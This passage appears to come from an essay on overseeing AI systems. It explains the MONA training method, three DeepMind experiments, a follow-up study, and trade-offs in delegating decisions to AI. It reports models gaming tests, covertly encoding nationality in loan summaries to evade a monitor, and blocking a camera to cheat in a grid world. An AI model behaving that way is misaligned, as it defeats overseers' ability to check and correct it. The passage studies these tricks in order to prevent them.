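Here r_i is the immediate reward and T is the last step. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA replaces all the later rewards with one number, A_i:

r_i + A_i.

A_i is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer (a person or another model) must make this estimate without seeing what the step leads to.

Suppose an action earns 1 point now and sets up a trick worth 10 points later. Ordinary training credits the action with 11 points. MONA counts only the point earned now plus any approval from an overseer. An overseer who sees no reason for the action gives it no approval, so it gets 1 point. A useful action that earns 1 point now and 3 in approval gets 4, so training favors it. The overseer can therefore prevent the trick without detecting it or knowing that it is possible.

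Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three experiments:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very easy tests, then programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA it earned less reward, but its programs did better on independent tests.
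- **Deciding on loans.** A model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then made decisions from its summaries. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while whether income exceeded expenses did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the finances of English applicants less favourably, which secretly passed on their nationality. With MONA, nationality did not affect its decisions.
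- **Moving boxes.** A program in a simple grid world had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the program to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. MONA taught it to push in one box, as intended.

The researchers designed these tasks to include a trick, so the results show that MONA can prevent such tricks but don't measure how common they are. The loan experiment is also weaker evidence about evading a monitor than it seems. A second model was meant to penalise mentions of nationality, but in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded them instead. The first model still hid the information, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality.

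Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for the box experiment from data that the original team released for a neural network version. The program cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA training, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time, but its overseer had perfect foresight. Heath replaced that overseer with a model that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. The best program trained this way never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have needed more training. The trial was too short to show whether a learned overseer would remain safe once the program became competent.

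MONA also depends on keeping outcomes out of the overseer's estimate. When the researchers approved each loan summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from it, the hidden signals returned. They therefore prefer foresight to simulated outcomes like those used to train the shopping assistant described earlier. In a longer task, such outcomes may reward a trick the overseer has not understood.

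The method doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. A system can still gain by misleading the overseer about the step it is taking, so approval remains a flawed measure.

MONA also reduces performance somewhat, because it discourages excellent strategies that the overseer doesn't understand as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult, if not impossible, for a system trained this way to find AlphaGo's move 37. Such a system can still do better than its overseer, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have made. The researchers intended MONA for much more capable systems than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for systems of that time, whose cheating they thought developers could usually detect and correct.

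### Three rules for delegation

The most cautious rule is to delegate only where a test precedes action. Its great advantage is that people don't have to trust the system, as with a proof that Lean has checked. It can also prevent irreversible losses if the test measures the right thing. Patients in CAST had to pass a test before they entered the main trial, but it measured their heartbeats rather than their survival. The rule also has the drawback of excluding most advice on mergers, foreign policy and other questions of strategy, where good advice might be worth the most.

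People could instead delegate wherever errors do little harm and can be reversed. A shop might let an AI reorder its stock and correct the mistakes as they appear. This often costs less than designing a test, and it can reveal problems nobody would have thought to test for. But someone has to decide in advance which errors would do little harm. Farquhar and colleagues point out that there are usually many ways to achieve something in the real world, so it's hard to define a set of safe actions that leaves out every dangerous one. Correcting errors afterwards also requires people to notice them, find a fix and replace the system before it does serious harm. Even small errors can become expensive if this takes too long, as the loss of 18,250 units shows.

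A third possibility is to use AI more widely, including for strategy, but let people choose only among options they understand. A minister might ask for ten ways to reduce the risk of war and discard any whose reasoning her staff can't follow. She could benefit from ideas her staff would never have had, without giving up the decision. But her staff may reject the best option because they can't follow it, or accept a bad one because they wrongly think they understand it. The rule also relies on people continuing to check the reasoning.

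Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a mathematical model to show why they might stop. A worker can do a task herself or give it to an AI and check the result. If she finds an error, she does the task again herself. Suppose she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and let φ be the share of the AI's errors that she finds. Delegated work then succeeds with probability

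0.65 + 0.35 × φ × 0.75.

This is higher than 75% only if she finds more than about 38% of the errors. But she may prefer to delegate even if she finds none. In the researchers' illustrative example, success is worth 8 units to her and 14 to her employer, while failure costs her 6 and her employer 12. Suppose the effort of doing the task herself costs her 3 units and her employer 0.9. The average values are then:

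| | Worker | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| She does the task herself | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| She delegates it without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |

In the model, the worker gains by delegating, though her employer would be better off if she did the task herself. A small change in her ability to find errors can make her switch from doing all the work herself to delegating all of it. The model doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but it shows that people who are careful and don't overestimate the AI can still have a good reason to stop checking.

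*HAIF* recommends setting aside time for checking, and also recording how often reviewers accept wrong answers. This should help with tasks whose errors are eventually discovered. When nobody can assess the advice, φ stays close to zero however hard people try, so the human choice may become a formality.

Refusing advice has a cost too. Suppose officials can't follow the reasoning behind an AI's plan, but think there is an 80% chance that it would beat their own plan by 10 units and a 20% chance that it would do 30 units worse. The average gain from following it is

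0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 units,

so they lose 2 units on average by refusing. If the bad outcome would cost 1,000 units instead, following the plan would lose 192 on average, and they should refuse even though the plan is probably good. When the stakes are lower, the answer depends heavily on how likely the AI is to be right. With a 70% chance instead of 80%, the first plan would lose 2 units on average instead of gaining 2. A record on checkable tasks may not be good enough evidence to tell those two chances apart.

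Officials can sometimes avoid the choice by asking for a smaller, reversible version of the plan. Otherwise, they are likely to overlook the harm refusing can do, because nobody sees what the rejected advice would have achieved. If the drugs in CAST had reduced deaths from 3% to 2%, waiting for the trial would have meant about one extra death for every hundred patients over ten months, and nobody could have said which patients the drugs would have saved.
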